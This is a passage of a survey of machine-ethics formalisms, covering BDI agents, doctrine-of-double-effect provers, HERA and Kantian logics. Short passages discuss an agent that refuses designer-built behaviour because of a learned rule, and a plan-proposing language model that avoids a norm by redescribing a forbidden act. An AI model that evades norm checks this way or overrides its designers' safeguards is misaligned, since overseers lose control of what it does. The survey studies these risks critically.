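Natalia Criado, Estefanía Argente and Vicente Botti replace the fixed order with numbers in *Normative Deliberation in Graded BDI Agents* (2010), where the agent attaches a degree to each belief, desire and intention. Additional components determine which norms apply and whether the agent complies, and a norm that the agent accepts becomes a desire with its own degree. For example, a desire for luxury with a degree of 0.8 would take priority over the hotel rule at 0.5, but not over a fire regulation at 0.95.

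This keeps the dress code from defeating every desire. But it also lets a strong enough desire defeat a norm, and a designer may not want a robot to break a safety rule just because it strongly desires to finish a job. Someone also has to decide how to compare the strength of a duty with the strength of a desire.

Tufiş and Ganascia (2015), in *Grafting Norms onto the BDI Agent Model*, deal with norms that an agent meets while it is running. Before adopting a new norm, the agent checks it against the norms it already follows and against its existing mental states and plans. If there is a conflict, it compares the consequences of the alternatives. In their science-fiction example, a household robot is forbidden to show affection to a baby who needs affection to survive. A fixed ban would give the wrong result, but comparing consequences allows the robot to break the ban, provided it can predict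 what will happen to the baby.

A ranking inside one agent cannot settle a conflict between agents. Boissier and colleagues model a drone that has to crash. They use a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to represent changes of state. The drone's decision agent wants to crash it on an outpost to minimise civilian casualties, but the human operator has relatives there and wants to crash it on a village instead. The agent holds authority over the drone, but the operator uses his or her right to take that authority back and crashes the drone on the village. The model records which values each party infringes, but the outcome depends on who has authority.

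### Judging one's own acts and other agents'

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a process that an agent can use both to choose its own acts and to judge those of others. Besides beliefs, desires and a list of actions, the agent stores:

- **value supports**, which link an act in some situation to a value, for example giving to a poor person to generosity;
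- **moral rules**, which label acts or values as moral or immoral in a situation;
- **ethical principles**, each of which returns "right" or "wrong" for an act, given what the agent can do, wants to do and considers moral;
- a **preference order** over the principles.

The agent works out which actions are possible, which are desirable and which are moral. It then checks every action against every principle, finds the highest-ranked principle that at least one action satisfies, and keeps all the actions that satisfy it.

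Cointe and colleagues tested this in Answer Set Programming, a kind of logic programming, with an agent called Robin Hood. Robin wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich, and he considers generosity to the poor moral. His highest-ranked principle calls for an act that is possible, moral and desired, but none of his eleven options is all three. His next principle allows a moral act he doesn't desire, provided nothing about it is immoral, so he gives to Paul, the only poor person. Stealing from Prince John, which he desires, satisfies only lower-ranked principles.

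Robin then judges Little John, who has given to Peter. In a *blind* judgement, Robin uses only his own beliefs and principles. He believes Peter isn't poor, so the program reports that Little John acted unethically. When the program replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's, by which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, it reports that Little John acted ethically. In a *fully informed* judgement, the program also replaces Robin's desires, rules and principles with Little John's, and so reproduces Little John's reasoning.

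The blind verdict is also harsh because the program calls an act unethical unless Robin would have judged it right for himself, and he would have judged only his best option right. The program would also have called Little John unethical for courting Marian or for doing nothing. A system that judges other people needs a category for acts that are permissible without being best.

Motives are also missing, because a principle's inputs are actions, beliefs, desires, moral rules and values, but not intentions. If Little John had paid Peter to keep quiet about a crime, his action would still be recorded as giving to Peter. A fully informed judge would know that Little John wanted Peter's silence, but someone can want a result without acting for the sake of it. Cointe and colleagues include double effect among the principles an agent might use, but only as a function that returns an answer. They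 don't show how it would determine which effects the agent intends.

### An ethical investor that can't sell

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier run the same process inside a BDI agent in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*. The agent's ordinary deliberation function forms an intention from the actions that pass. The norms therefore filter actions before the agent has formed an intention that they could examine.

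The agents were written in Jason and traded in a simulated stock market on a laptop. Each asset had ten agents that placed random orders to create activity. Eight more agents only speculated. They bought when the average price over the last twenty minutes was above the average over the last forty and sold otherwise, but did the reverse when the price left its usual range. Two ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades were desirable, but also applied moral rules about the environment. Every agent began with a random portfolio worth about €500.

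The ethical agents believed the French energy company EDF produced nuclear power. Under their value supports, trading its shares helped to fight climate change but failed to promote renewable energy, so they classed it as both moral and immoral. None of their principles allowed an act that was immoral in any respect. They believed the equipment maker Legrand had an environmental label, which made trading its shares moral. In the run that Cointe and colleagues analyse, the ethical agent traded Legrand most and never traded EDF.

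The agents followed their rules, but the rules didn't distinguish trades by their purpose. An investor who objects to nuclear power would normally want to sell any EDF shares. The ethical agent had to keep any it started with, because selling them to get rid of them counted as the same act as selling them for profit. It could also satisfy its favourite principle by selling shares in a company it approved of. Separate rules for buying and selling would fix both problems, but a trader can also sell shares briefly to buy them back at a lower price, and only the trader's plan would distinguish that from selling to get rid of them.

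Cointe and colleagues couldn't say how much profit the ethics cost compared with a serious trading strategy, or how more ethical agents would affect the market. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* develops the way agents judge one another's ethics. Each agent builds up an image of how ethically the others behave and uses it to decide whether to cooperate.

### SophoLab

Vincent Wiegel built SophoLab to test philosophical theories through experiments with software agents. According to Boissier and colleagues, these are BDI agents written in JACK, and the modelling language includes deontic epistemic action logic. This logic, from Jeroen van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst, combines operators for obligation, for knowledge or belief, and for seeing to it that something is the case.

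The combination is useful for duties about what other people find out. Let *d* be a patient's diagnosis, *h* the hospital and *e* the patient's employer. "The hospital ought to see to it that the employer doesn't know the diagnosis" becomes

O[*h*]¬K*ₑ* *d*

This formula covers any way the employer could come to know, whereas a rule that only forbade the hospital to send the file would permit it to leave the file on a public server. But if O is the plain obligation operator, the formula means only that it ought to be that the hospital keeps the employer from knowing, and Horty's gambling case applies to it. JACK also doesn't reason in the logic, so a programmer has to translate each formula into plans and beliefs, and what has been proved about the formula may not hold for the program.

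Helder Coelho and António Carlos da Rocha Costa objected that moral conduct takes more than obligations added to means-ends reasoning, and proposed further layers for moral judgement and emotion. Cointe and colleagues deliberately leave emotion out so that an agent can justify its actions by its values, rules and principles. Leaving it out seems the better choice for a system that must justify its verdicts to an inspector, although it may be a poor model of how people judge.

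The designs differ in what they store and compute:

| Design | Stored | Computed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BOID | Rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and their order | One or more sets of compatible conclusions |
| Criado and colleagues | Norms, and graded beliefs, desires and intentions | Which norms to accept, and how strongly |
| Tufiş and Ganascia | Norms, plans and mental states | Whether a new norm conflicts with them |
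| Cointe and colleagues | Values, moral rules and ranked principles | The right acts, for oneself or for another agent |
| SophoLab | Beliefs, goals, plans and duties, some of them about knowledge | What agents following a moral theory do |

### From an end to the means

If a norm enters the loop as a source of goals, the agent also needs to know what the goal requires of it. A robot that ought to get blood to a ward ought to collect the blood first. Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, formalise claims of the form "in order to achieve this, you ought to do that". They use a structural causal model and a ranking of results. "In order that G, it ought to be that M" is true when:

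1. G is false now.
2. Setting M would make G true.
3. No other setting of the variables that makes G true leads to a better outcome.

In one example, John is overweight and can take up sport or take pills. Either would make him lose weight, but the pills have side effects, and avoiding side effects ranks above losing weight. John therefore ought to take up sport in order to lose weight, but has no such obligation to take the pills.

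The logic has a complete set of axioms and, like the one-agent stit logic, is NP-complete. But the definition needs three changes before a planner can use it.

Condition 3 covers every setting of the variables, including ones that nobody can bring about. The dental patient's visit causes both a filling and pain, but setting the filling directly, without a visit, spares her the pain. That outcome is better, so by the definition it is false that she ought to go to the dentist in order to have the filling. The problem doesn't arise in John's case because sport has no ranked drawbacks. Comparing M only with things the agent can do would fix it.

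Condition 3 also allows ties. With the two identical lifts, it implies that the robot ought to take the first in order to deliver the blood, and also that it ought to take the second. A better condition would imply only that the robot ought to take one or the other.

Finally, the definition compares M only with other ways of reaching G. Yan and He explain that the pills aren't obligatory because they would leave John worse off than he is now, but none of the conditions includes that comparison. With condition 3 restricted to available acts, John would be obliged to take the pills to lose weight if he couldn't do sport, even though staying overweight without side effects ranks higher.

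The goal doesn't have to be a duty, or even permissible. One of the examples, from the philosopher Stephen Finlay, is "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd," which can be true even if Max is a murderer. To derive a real duty to take the means, a builder needs two more premises: that the agent ought to reach the end, and that a duty to reach an end implies a duty to take the means. If the robot ought to deliver the blood, and ought to collect it in order to deliver it, then it ought to collect it. Yan and He's axioms don't include the second premise, which needs an exception for ends that don't justify even the best available means. Without that exception, a duty to deliver the blood on time could imply a duty to run somebody over in the corridor.

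### Verifying what the agent decides

Because a BDI agent's beliefs, goals and intentions are explicit data, engineers can prove properties of how it makes decisions. The main method is model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that violates a stated property. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) describes two obstacles. Engineers often have to rewrite the agent in the checker's own language, partly by hand, with no guarantee that the new version matches the original. The number of states can also explode, because every extra input and every pass through the agent's loop multiplies the combinations to check.

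Dennis, Fisher and colleagues use a framework called MCAPL to check the agent program itself. They have applied it to agents that make ethical choices, including Ethan, which ranks plans by how badly they violate ethical principles. A typical property they check is that whenever the agent picks a plan that breaks a principle, it believes every other available plan is worse. Properties can also involve goals and intentions, so an engineer can check that an agent never *intends* a certain harm, as well as that it never performs a certain act.

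As in the smart home, such a proof takes the agent's beliefs as given. If a faulty sensor leads a rescue robot to believe that a building is empty, the robot can demolish it with people inside and still satisfy the property that it never knowingly endangers anyone.

Learning causes a different problem, since a proof about an agent's original rules may not hold for the rules it learns later. Costantini proposes that agents also check themselves while they run. The designer writes a condition with up to four parts: the events that trigger the check, the property that should then hold over some period, the later events that would make the check irrelevant, and a repair to carry out if the property fails. A repair may even replace part of the agent's program. The same mechanism can make an agent refuse to do something its designers built in if it has since learned an ethical rule against it.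 This is useful when the learned rule is right, but a mistaken rule could disable a safeguard.

### Acts that no plan describes

An agent that chooses from a library of plans can only judge the plans in that library. Suppose the hospital robot has three plans for delivering blood, and each would break some norm. Ethan's method picks the least bad of the three, and the model checker confirms that it did. A nurse would have phoned a porter, but the robot has no plan for that. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the robot chose the least bad of its plans. No check on the agent's choices would reveal that a better option was missing from the library.

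A language model could generate options that no programmer had written down. The GRACE architecture of 2026 is a step toward this, although it isn't a BDI agent. It separates reasoning about what is permissible from the component that chooses actions, which can be a language model, and adds a guard that enforces the result of that reasoning.

In a BDI agent, a language model could take over the third step of the loop and propose goals and plans, before the norms are applied. Someone or something would then have to describe each proposal in the norms' terms. In the stock market, "sell the EDF shares" and "stop investing in nuclear power" could describe the same order, but the existing rules forbid the first and don't cover the second. If the model that proposes the plan also writes the description, it can avoid a norm by describing the forbidden act differently. It would be safer to generate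 the description separately, using the plan's steps and predicted effects, but this would still leave out the purpose unless the agent's stored goal was included.

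## Checking an act against the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is for acts that have both good and bad effects. To apply it, a program has to know what an act causes, what the agent intends and what is forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state the doctrine in five clauses. An act complies when:

1. It isn't forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount.
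3. The agent intends good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that it didn't have to act.

They formalise the first four and leave the fifth to future work.

### Operators defined by proof rules

Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, extends the event calculus, which represents events and lasting conditions on a timeline. It adds operators that take an agent and a time, such as K(*a*, *t*, φ) for "agent *a* knows at time *t* that φ". The operators B, D and I represent belief, desire and intention in the same way. The obligation operator O also takes a situation, so a duty holds only relative to circumstances. This is meant to block contradictions like the one about Jones and the surgery.

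Most logics of belief and intention interpret their operators using possible worlds, which tends to make the operators closed under logical consequence. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds and define each operator by its proof rules, so designers can choose the rules one at a time. Under the published rules, an agent knows and believes everything provable from what it knows and believes, but there is no such rule for intention. The dental patient can therefore intend the filling and be certain of the pain without intending the pain.

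The drawback is that it is harder to show that something does *not* follow. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm shows this for stit by returning a model in which the formula is false. Here the prover has to search for a proof and fail, and since first-order logic is undecidable, the search may never end.

### The formal clauses

Let Γ be the program's premises, and let H be the last moment it considers.

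| Clause | What the program checks |
| --- | --- |
| F1 | Γ doesn't prove that the agent ought not to do the act in this situation |
| F2 | The values of the conditions the act starts, minus the values of those it ends, add up to more than a threshold γ over all moments up to H |
| F3a | Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect |
| F3b | Γ doesn't prove that the agent intends any bad effect |
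| F4 | Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one |

As printed, F1 has an extra negation sign and would reject acts that are provably *not* forbidden. The paper also states one condition on F3a only in words: F2 must still hold when the program ignores every good effect the agent doesn't intend.

Undecidability affects clauses F1 and F3b. If the prover runs out of time while looking for a bad intention, the program must not report that there is none.

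A later horizon H brings more bad effects into F3b and F4, which supports Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's claim that it gives a stronger version of the doctrine. But it can also make F2 easier to satisfy, because F2 adds up values moment by moment. A gain of 0.1 per moment passes a threshold of 0.5 after six moments, so a builder who extends the horizon should also raise the threshold.

### Finding the means by deleting objects

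F4 needs a definition of "means". To test whether one effect is a means to a later one, the program lists the objects that the first effect mentions, deletes every premise that mentions any of them, and runs the timeline again. If the later effect no longer happens, the first was a means to it. (The printed formula has this backwards as well, and keeps the premises it should delete.)

One of their examples is a stone thrown at a window. Without the premises about the stone, the window doesn't break, so the throw was a means to breaking it. They admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an object. For example, the description of hitting a window with a bat mentions the window, so the program deletes the premises about the window along with those about the bat.

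In the trolley cases, this is almost the same as Thomson's thought experiment of making the one person vanish. It also avoids the closeness problem in the push case. Deleting the man removes both the collision and his death, so nobody has to decide which of them saved the others.

But the definition can mistake a side effect for a means, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital robot sends a porter to deliver blood along a wet corridor, and the porter slips, gets up and delivers it. Without the porter there is no delivery, so the fall counts as a means to it and the robot's request fails F4. In the case of the heavy man stuck in the mouth of the flooding cave, everybody else would get out if he weren't there, so his death counts as a side effect and F4 permits using dynamite to remove him. The test misses this harm because it only detects people whose presence is useful, and he is in the way.

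### Switch and push in the prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated versions of switch and push in which two people, instead of five, are in danger at positions 4 and 5 on the main track. In switch, a third person is at position 3 on the side track. In push, the agent pushes him onto position 3 of the main track. A death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5.

The agent's intention comes from its duty, by a proof rule with three premises:

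1. The agent knows that it is in the trolley situation.
2. It believes that in this situation it ought to ensure that neither of the two ever dies.
3. It really does have this duty.

The rule's conclusion is that the agent intends that neither of them ever dies. A programmer enters the duty by hand. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to derive it from something more basic, but they point out that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people on the track.

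For F2, the act starts one death (−1) and prevents two (+2), so from then on the total is 1, which is above the threshold. This works only if preventing a death counts as ending it. On a strict reading of the formula, a death that never happens neither starts nor ends, so switch would fail F2.

| | Switch | Push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premises | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
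| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F4 | Holds (0.49 s) | Fails (0.055 s) |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, and all three clauses held in both. Together with the earlier checks, this means that the switch case complies with the doctrine and the push case doesn't. All the checks took a little over four seconds for a scenario with three people and two tracks, which is too slow for a car facing an imminent collision.

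Only F4 separates the two cases. The derived intention is the same in both, so removing the intention operator from the program would not change either verdict. The agent that pushes the man passes F3b because no rule derives an intention of the means from an intention of the end. Without that rule, the program lacks Bratman's third role for intentions and treats the pusher's excuse ("I intended only that he stop the trolley") as true.

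The intention clauses would matter only if the test included two agents who do the same thing with the same effects but different intentions. Adding one premise to the 39 for switch, that the agent intends the third person's death because he is an enemy, makes F3b fail and leaves the results for F1, F2 and F4 unchanged. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that differ in this way, but don't simulate them.

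F3a can also determine the verdict. Suppose the bystander diverts the trolley to save a friend and doesn't care about the other person on the track. Without the unintended rescue, the total is −1 + 1 = 0, which is below the threshold, so she isn't permitted to save the two people unless she intends to save both. That seems wrong, since her action is the same as in the permitted case.

### Checking a formula in a model

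Martin Mose Bentzen's *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016) combines stit models of a single moment with causal graphs, and represents an agent's intentions as a set of consequences. *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016) states that whether double effect permits an act depends on whether a certain formula is true in the model.

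Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) implemented this in software in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agent". Its models have much the same entries as the smart home's, including a handwritten list of what the agent intends by each action. Anything not on that list counts as not intended. The models have finitely many variables, each either true or false, so the check always finishes.

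HERA's five conditions resemble clauses 1 to 4, but its test for a means is different. One consequence is a means to another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Lindner and colleagues apply this test to an example in which a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). The robot intends only his health, and the benefit outweighs the harm. The lie fails only one condition, because the false belief is a means to his health.

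HERA changes one variable at a time instead of deleting a person, so the closeness problem arises again. In the equations for push, the collision saves the five and also kills the man. If the modeller assigns the negative utility to his death, the program computes what would happen if he survived the collision. The five would still live, so his death isn't a means and HERA permits the push. If the modeller assigns the negative utility to the collision, HERA forbids the push.

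Something similar happens in their boat case, where the crew can throw the biggest passenger overboard to stop an overloaded boat from sinking. HERA permits this, and Lindner and colleagues explain the verdict by saying that he would have drowned anyway. But suppose he has a life jacket that would save him if the boat sank but not if the crew threw him overboard. The conditions would still permit throwing him overboard, because his death isn't what keeps the boat afloat.

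Both systems have difficulty with inaction. F2 requires a net benefit and F3a an intended good, and doing nothing may have neither. HERA also requires an intended positive consequence, and its results list "refrain" as "not applicable". A supervisor that applied the clauses to every option in the push case could reject both pushing the man and leaving him alone. It should apply the doctrine only to acts that cause some harm, and assess other options separately.

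### Two logic programs

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) also starts from the event calculus, but writes it in Answer Set Programming. It keeps the ethical rules in a separate layer from the facts about the world. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, such as the right to life. The program traces which events cause or prevent which others, and an act is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. In push, the trolley's crash into the onlooker prevents its crash into the five, so the program forbids pushing. In switch, the switching itself prevents the crash into the five, so the program permits it. If the numbers of people on the two tracks are swapped, the program forbids switching.

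Berreby and colleagues don't include a separate clause for intention. They argue that using an event as a means amounts to intending it, so one rule covers both unless someone models intentions explicitly. The trolley simulations support this, but their program doesn't distinguish the enemy's killer from any other bystander.

They also criticise an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, in which the programmer labelled each killing as intentional or not, so the program did not work this out itself. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* replaces the labels with a test that counts a harm as a means if the goal would have failed had the harm not happened. By this test, the civilian deaths are a means for the terror bomber, since without them the war would have gone on, and a side effect for the tactical bomber.

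Asking whether a harm is necessary to the plan gives the wrong answer when there is more harm than the plan needs. Pereira and Saptawijaya imagine two allied countries that both bomb civilians, when the deaths caused by either country would be enough to end the war. Neither set of deaths is necessary by itself, so they have the program remove both at once. The other two systems have no such step. If somebody pushes two heavy men off the bridge and either would have stopped the trolley, neither man is necessary. Both deaths then pass F4 and HERA's condition, so killing a second person makes the act permissible. Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist for such cases. Berreby and colleagues follow the chain of events that actually occurred, so by their rules the first crash still prevents the others.

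| System | Source of intentions | A harm is a means if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Derived from a duty | The good effect fails without the objects involved in the harm |
| HERA | Listed by the modeller | The good effect fails without the harm |
| Berreby and colleagues | None | It causes the good event or prevents the bad one |
| Pereira and Saptawijaya | None, apart from the goal | The goal fails without the harm |

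### The owner of the knife

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that both logic programs are *extensional*, meaning that swapping names for the same thing doesn't change what is true. Knowledge and intention don't work like this. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that the killer is Moe. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, the program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows the killer is Moe, which contradicts what we supposed.

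The same swap would cause a serious error about intention. If a robot intends to unplug the machine by the door, unaware that it is a patient's ventilator, replacing "the machine by the door" with "the patient's ventilator" would wrongly turn an accident into an intention to unplug the ventilator. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's prover prevents this by treating each statement about knowledge or intention as a single symbol during ordinary first-order reasoning, so the names inside the statement can't be replaced.

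The objection applies to programs that have a predicate for knowledge and can state that two names refer to the same thing. But the trolley and bombing programs have no such predicate, and in ordinary logic programming different names stand for different things, so "Moe is the owner of the knife" can't be written as an equation. The objection doesn't apply to HERA either, but for a different reason. Lindner and Bentzen describe its core as a model checker, and its intentions are list entries that contain no names to swap.

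These systems avoid the false conclusion because they cannot describe the detective at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own simpler definition of a means also assumes that each thing has only one name. This limitation does not matter in the trolley cases, where the agent knows everything relevant, but it would matter for a robot that has to judge whether someone unplugged a ventilator by mistake.

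### The clause left out

The fifth clause combines regret, meaning that the agent would rather not be in this situation, with the idea that the act is unavoidable. Either can hold without the other, since someone may regret a harm they could easily have avoided or be delighted by one they couldn't avoid. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord omit the clause because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute.

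Regret would distinguish the two cars, since only the first would prefer that there were no dog in the road. But regret concerns the agent's attitude, so Thomson's objection to intention applies equally to it.

Leaving out unavoidability is more serious. Suppose the bystander can reach a brake that would stop the trolley and hurt nobody. Diverting the trolley still passes F1 to F4, because none of them compares the act with its alternatives. HERA's double-effect conditions and Berreby and colleagues' rules don't make this comparison either. A program can check unavoidability without a theory of regret, by running the same simulation for each available act and rejecting any that does more harm than another with the same benefits.

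### Triple effect

Many philosophers agree with Thomson that diverting the trolley in the loop case is permissible. To allow this, Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order that* something happen from acting *because* it will. The bystander diverts the trolley to save the five. She wouldn't divert it if the man on the side track weren't there to stop it from looping back to them, so she acts because it will hit him. According to Kamm, she need not be acting in order that it hit him.

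Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it, and they say that their clauses cover it. The obvious way to get triple effect from these clauses is to drop F4 and keep F3b. The loop case would then pass, but so would the push case, which failed only F4. They didn't simulate a loop case, so they didn't encounter this problem. To forbid the push without F4, the calculus would need a rule for inferring that the pusher intends to hit the man.

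Pereira and Saptawijaya model the loop case. Their program finds that the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the man, so double effect forbids diverting it. For triple effect, the program checks whether the man would have escaped if nobody had pushed him onto the track. In the loop case nobody pushed him, so the program permits diverting the trolley. It forbids this in a variant where the agent also pushes the man onto the side track.

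The program reaches the verdicts Kamm wants without representing her distinction. It checks instead how the man came to be on the track. A bystander who diverts the trolley in order to hit an enemy already on the track would therefore pass, although she clearly acts in order that harm occur.

### Uncertainty and later versions

The 2017 clauses treat every effect as certain. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) adds five grades of belief, from "acceptable" to "certain", to a smaller version of the calculus. A conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise. The system compares two statements by their probabilities if it has them. Otherwise it compares how easy they are to prove, or how little the premises would have to change to make them provable. The last comparison also works for statements the agent knows to be false, which is a first step towards the missing fifth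 clause.

HERA can represent uncertainty about values. In one example, a robot has no information about whether baking a cake or killing three people is good, so it assigns each act a 0.5 probability of being permissible under double effect. After it observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, the probabilities become 0.8 for baking and 0.2 for killing. A probability of 0.2 is still too high for killing three people, so the robot needs a better starting point than 0.5 for each act.

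Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia extend their approach to a variety of ethical theories in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018) adds counterfactuals to its account of causes. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report that researchers have also used the calculus for virtue ethics and weakness of will. They also sketch part of a better proof method for the calculus.

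In the smart home that Dennis and Fisher described in 2024, applying the means clause literally rules out an evacuation. The lights have negative utility because they use electricity, but nobody would get out without them. A negative consequence is therefore a means to a positive one, which the clause forbids.

Giving the lights a smaller negative utility wouldn't help, because the means clause doesn't depend on how bad the means is. Assigning the negative utility to the act of switching them on wouldn't help either, since the act would then be bad in itself and fail the first clause. The builder has to mark which negative utilities are harms to somebody and apply the means clause only to those.

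## Representing the will in Kantian systems

Kant's best-known test, unlike the doctrine of double effect, applies to the maxim behind an act. A maxim passes if the agent could will that everybody act on it. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways for a machine to apply the test: looking for plain inconsistency, using commonsense reasoning that allows exceptions, or checking coherence as people do when they revise their beliefs. Lindner and Bentzen note that Powers supplied neither a detailed formalisation nor a program. A related paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, raises the worry that a consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

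### Why the test takes a maxim

Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, discusses a mother whose rule is to kill any of her babies that weighs less than six pounds. Every mother could follow this rule, so a search for contradictions finds none. Korsgaard objects that the rule isn't a maxim, because it leaves out the mother's reason. Kant's test is meant to show whether a reason is good enough to act on, so a program can't run the test on the act alone. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, cites Kant's statement that ethics gives laws for the maxims of actions, not for actions.

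Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction to look for. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act would be impossible once everybody did it. This rules out false promises, since nobody could make a promise to repay if such promises no longer existed. It doesn't rule out killing, which stays possible however many people do it. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends and Olson also uses, a maxim fails if the act would no longer serve its purpose once everyone with that purpose did it. A false promise to repay fails because lenders would stop believing such promises. Murdering a rival to get a job fails because the murderer wants to keep the job, and everyone else who wanted it would murder her.

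The practical reading also resolves the old objection that nobody could universalise helping the poor because there would soon be no poor people left. The purpose of helping is to relieve poverty, and universal help would do that.

The test can also reject harmless acts. Suppose a hospital robot recharges at three in the morning because the charger is free then. If every robot that wanted a free charger came at three, none would find one, so the maxim fails. Yet the robot has done nothing wrong, and its maxim passes if we describe it as "recharge when the charger is free". A program therefore needs the right description of the maxim as well as the right test.

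### Lies and jokes in Isabelle

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, put the practical reading into Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can find some by itself. The base is an existing logic in which obligations hold relative to a context. Singh added about a hundred lines, including Kant's test as an axiom. The main definitions are:

- **Maxim:** circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. ("When short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money.")
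- **Willing:** an agent wills the maxim when, in every world where C holds, the agent does A.
- **Effective:** the maxim is effective when G holds if and only if the agent wills the maxim.
- **Not universalisable:** if everybody wills the maxim, it isn't effective.

By the axiom, a well-formed maxim that isn't universalisable is prohibited.

Singh tried this on lies and jokes, both of which involve knowingly uttering a falsehood. A lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, while a joke doesn't need to be believed. Singh also assumed that if everybody uttered a particular falsehood, nobody would believe it. Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. A system that judges only the act can't produce this kind of result, because the act is the same in both cases.

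However, the definition of willing doesn't mention the goal. If Karli makes false promises whenever she is short of cash, by this definition she wills the maxim of doing so to get money, and also the maxims of doing so to annoy Jan or to practise her acting. The program uses the goal to check whether a maxim is well formed and effective, but it can't use the goal to work out which maxim is Karli's, so somebody has to supply that. Also, at a world where she has plenty of cash, the condition "if she is short of cash, she makes a false promise" is true of her whatever she does.

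Singh introduced the definition of a well-formed maxim to exclude maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", because the axiom was inconsistent without it. The definition has a worse problem, since as printed it requires "if C then G" and "if C then A" to be false at every world. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the circumstances of a well-formed maxim hold at every world, the agent never does the act, and the goal never comes about. Singh's paper prints an example from a countermodel finder in which the maxim has exactly this pattern.

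It follows that the agent never wills the maxim. "Everybody wills it" is therefore false, so any conditional with that antecedent is true, including the one that defines "not universalisable". The axiom thus prohibits every well-formed maxim.

Isabelle's proof that lying is prohibited doesn't use the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust, so the same steps would also prove that the joke is prohibited. The proof that joking is permissible doesn't use Kant's test. With these definitions, the system can derive that the joke is both permissible and prohibited.

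Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether obligations ever conflict and whether the system can prohibit natural acts like killing. The new system passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the base logic passed none. None of the tests checks whether the system can permit something innocent.

The definition is easy to correct by requiring only that C doesn't *guarantee* A or G, meaning that C holds without the act A in at least one world and without the goal G in at least one world. The argument against lying then works as Singh intended, because universal lying destroys belief and the goal requires belief. Someone would have to check again that the axiom is consistent. The system would also need a rule for deriving permissions, since the axiom only states when a maxim is prohibited.

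### A logic with an operator for the will

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic represents willing directly. It has four main expressions:

| Expression | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Does(*a*, *b*) | Agent *a* does action *b* |
| Causes(φ, ψ) | The act (or omission) φ causes ψ |
| Wills(*a*, φ) | Agent *a* wills that φ be true |
| For(φ, ψ) | The maxim of doing φ for the purpose ψ |

Six rules connect them:

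| Rule | Content |
| --- | --- |
| R1 | If φ causes ψ, then φ implies ψ |
| R2 | Nobody wills something and also wills its opposite |
| R3 | If φ implies ψ, anyone who wills φ wills ψ |
| R4 | Willing has preconditions, one of which is being alive |
| R5 | Anyone who acts for a purpose does the act and wills the purpose |
| R6 | If someone does φ for the purpose ψ, then φ causes ψ |

The program universalises a maxim by replacing the names in it with variables. For example, Karli's maxim is to make Jan a false promise in order to have travel money. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes somebody a false promise. A maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from the background premises and the assumption that the agent wills both the maxim and the universal law.

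The false-promise proof needs three background premises:

- **B1.** Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3.** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

It then goes as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, the law implies that somebody makes a false promise, so by R3 she wills that too.
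2. By B3 and R3, she wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2 and R3, she wills that her own promise to Jan does *not* cause her to have travel money.
4. By R2, she doesn't will that it does.
5. But she also wills her maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her promise *does* cause her to have the money.

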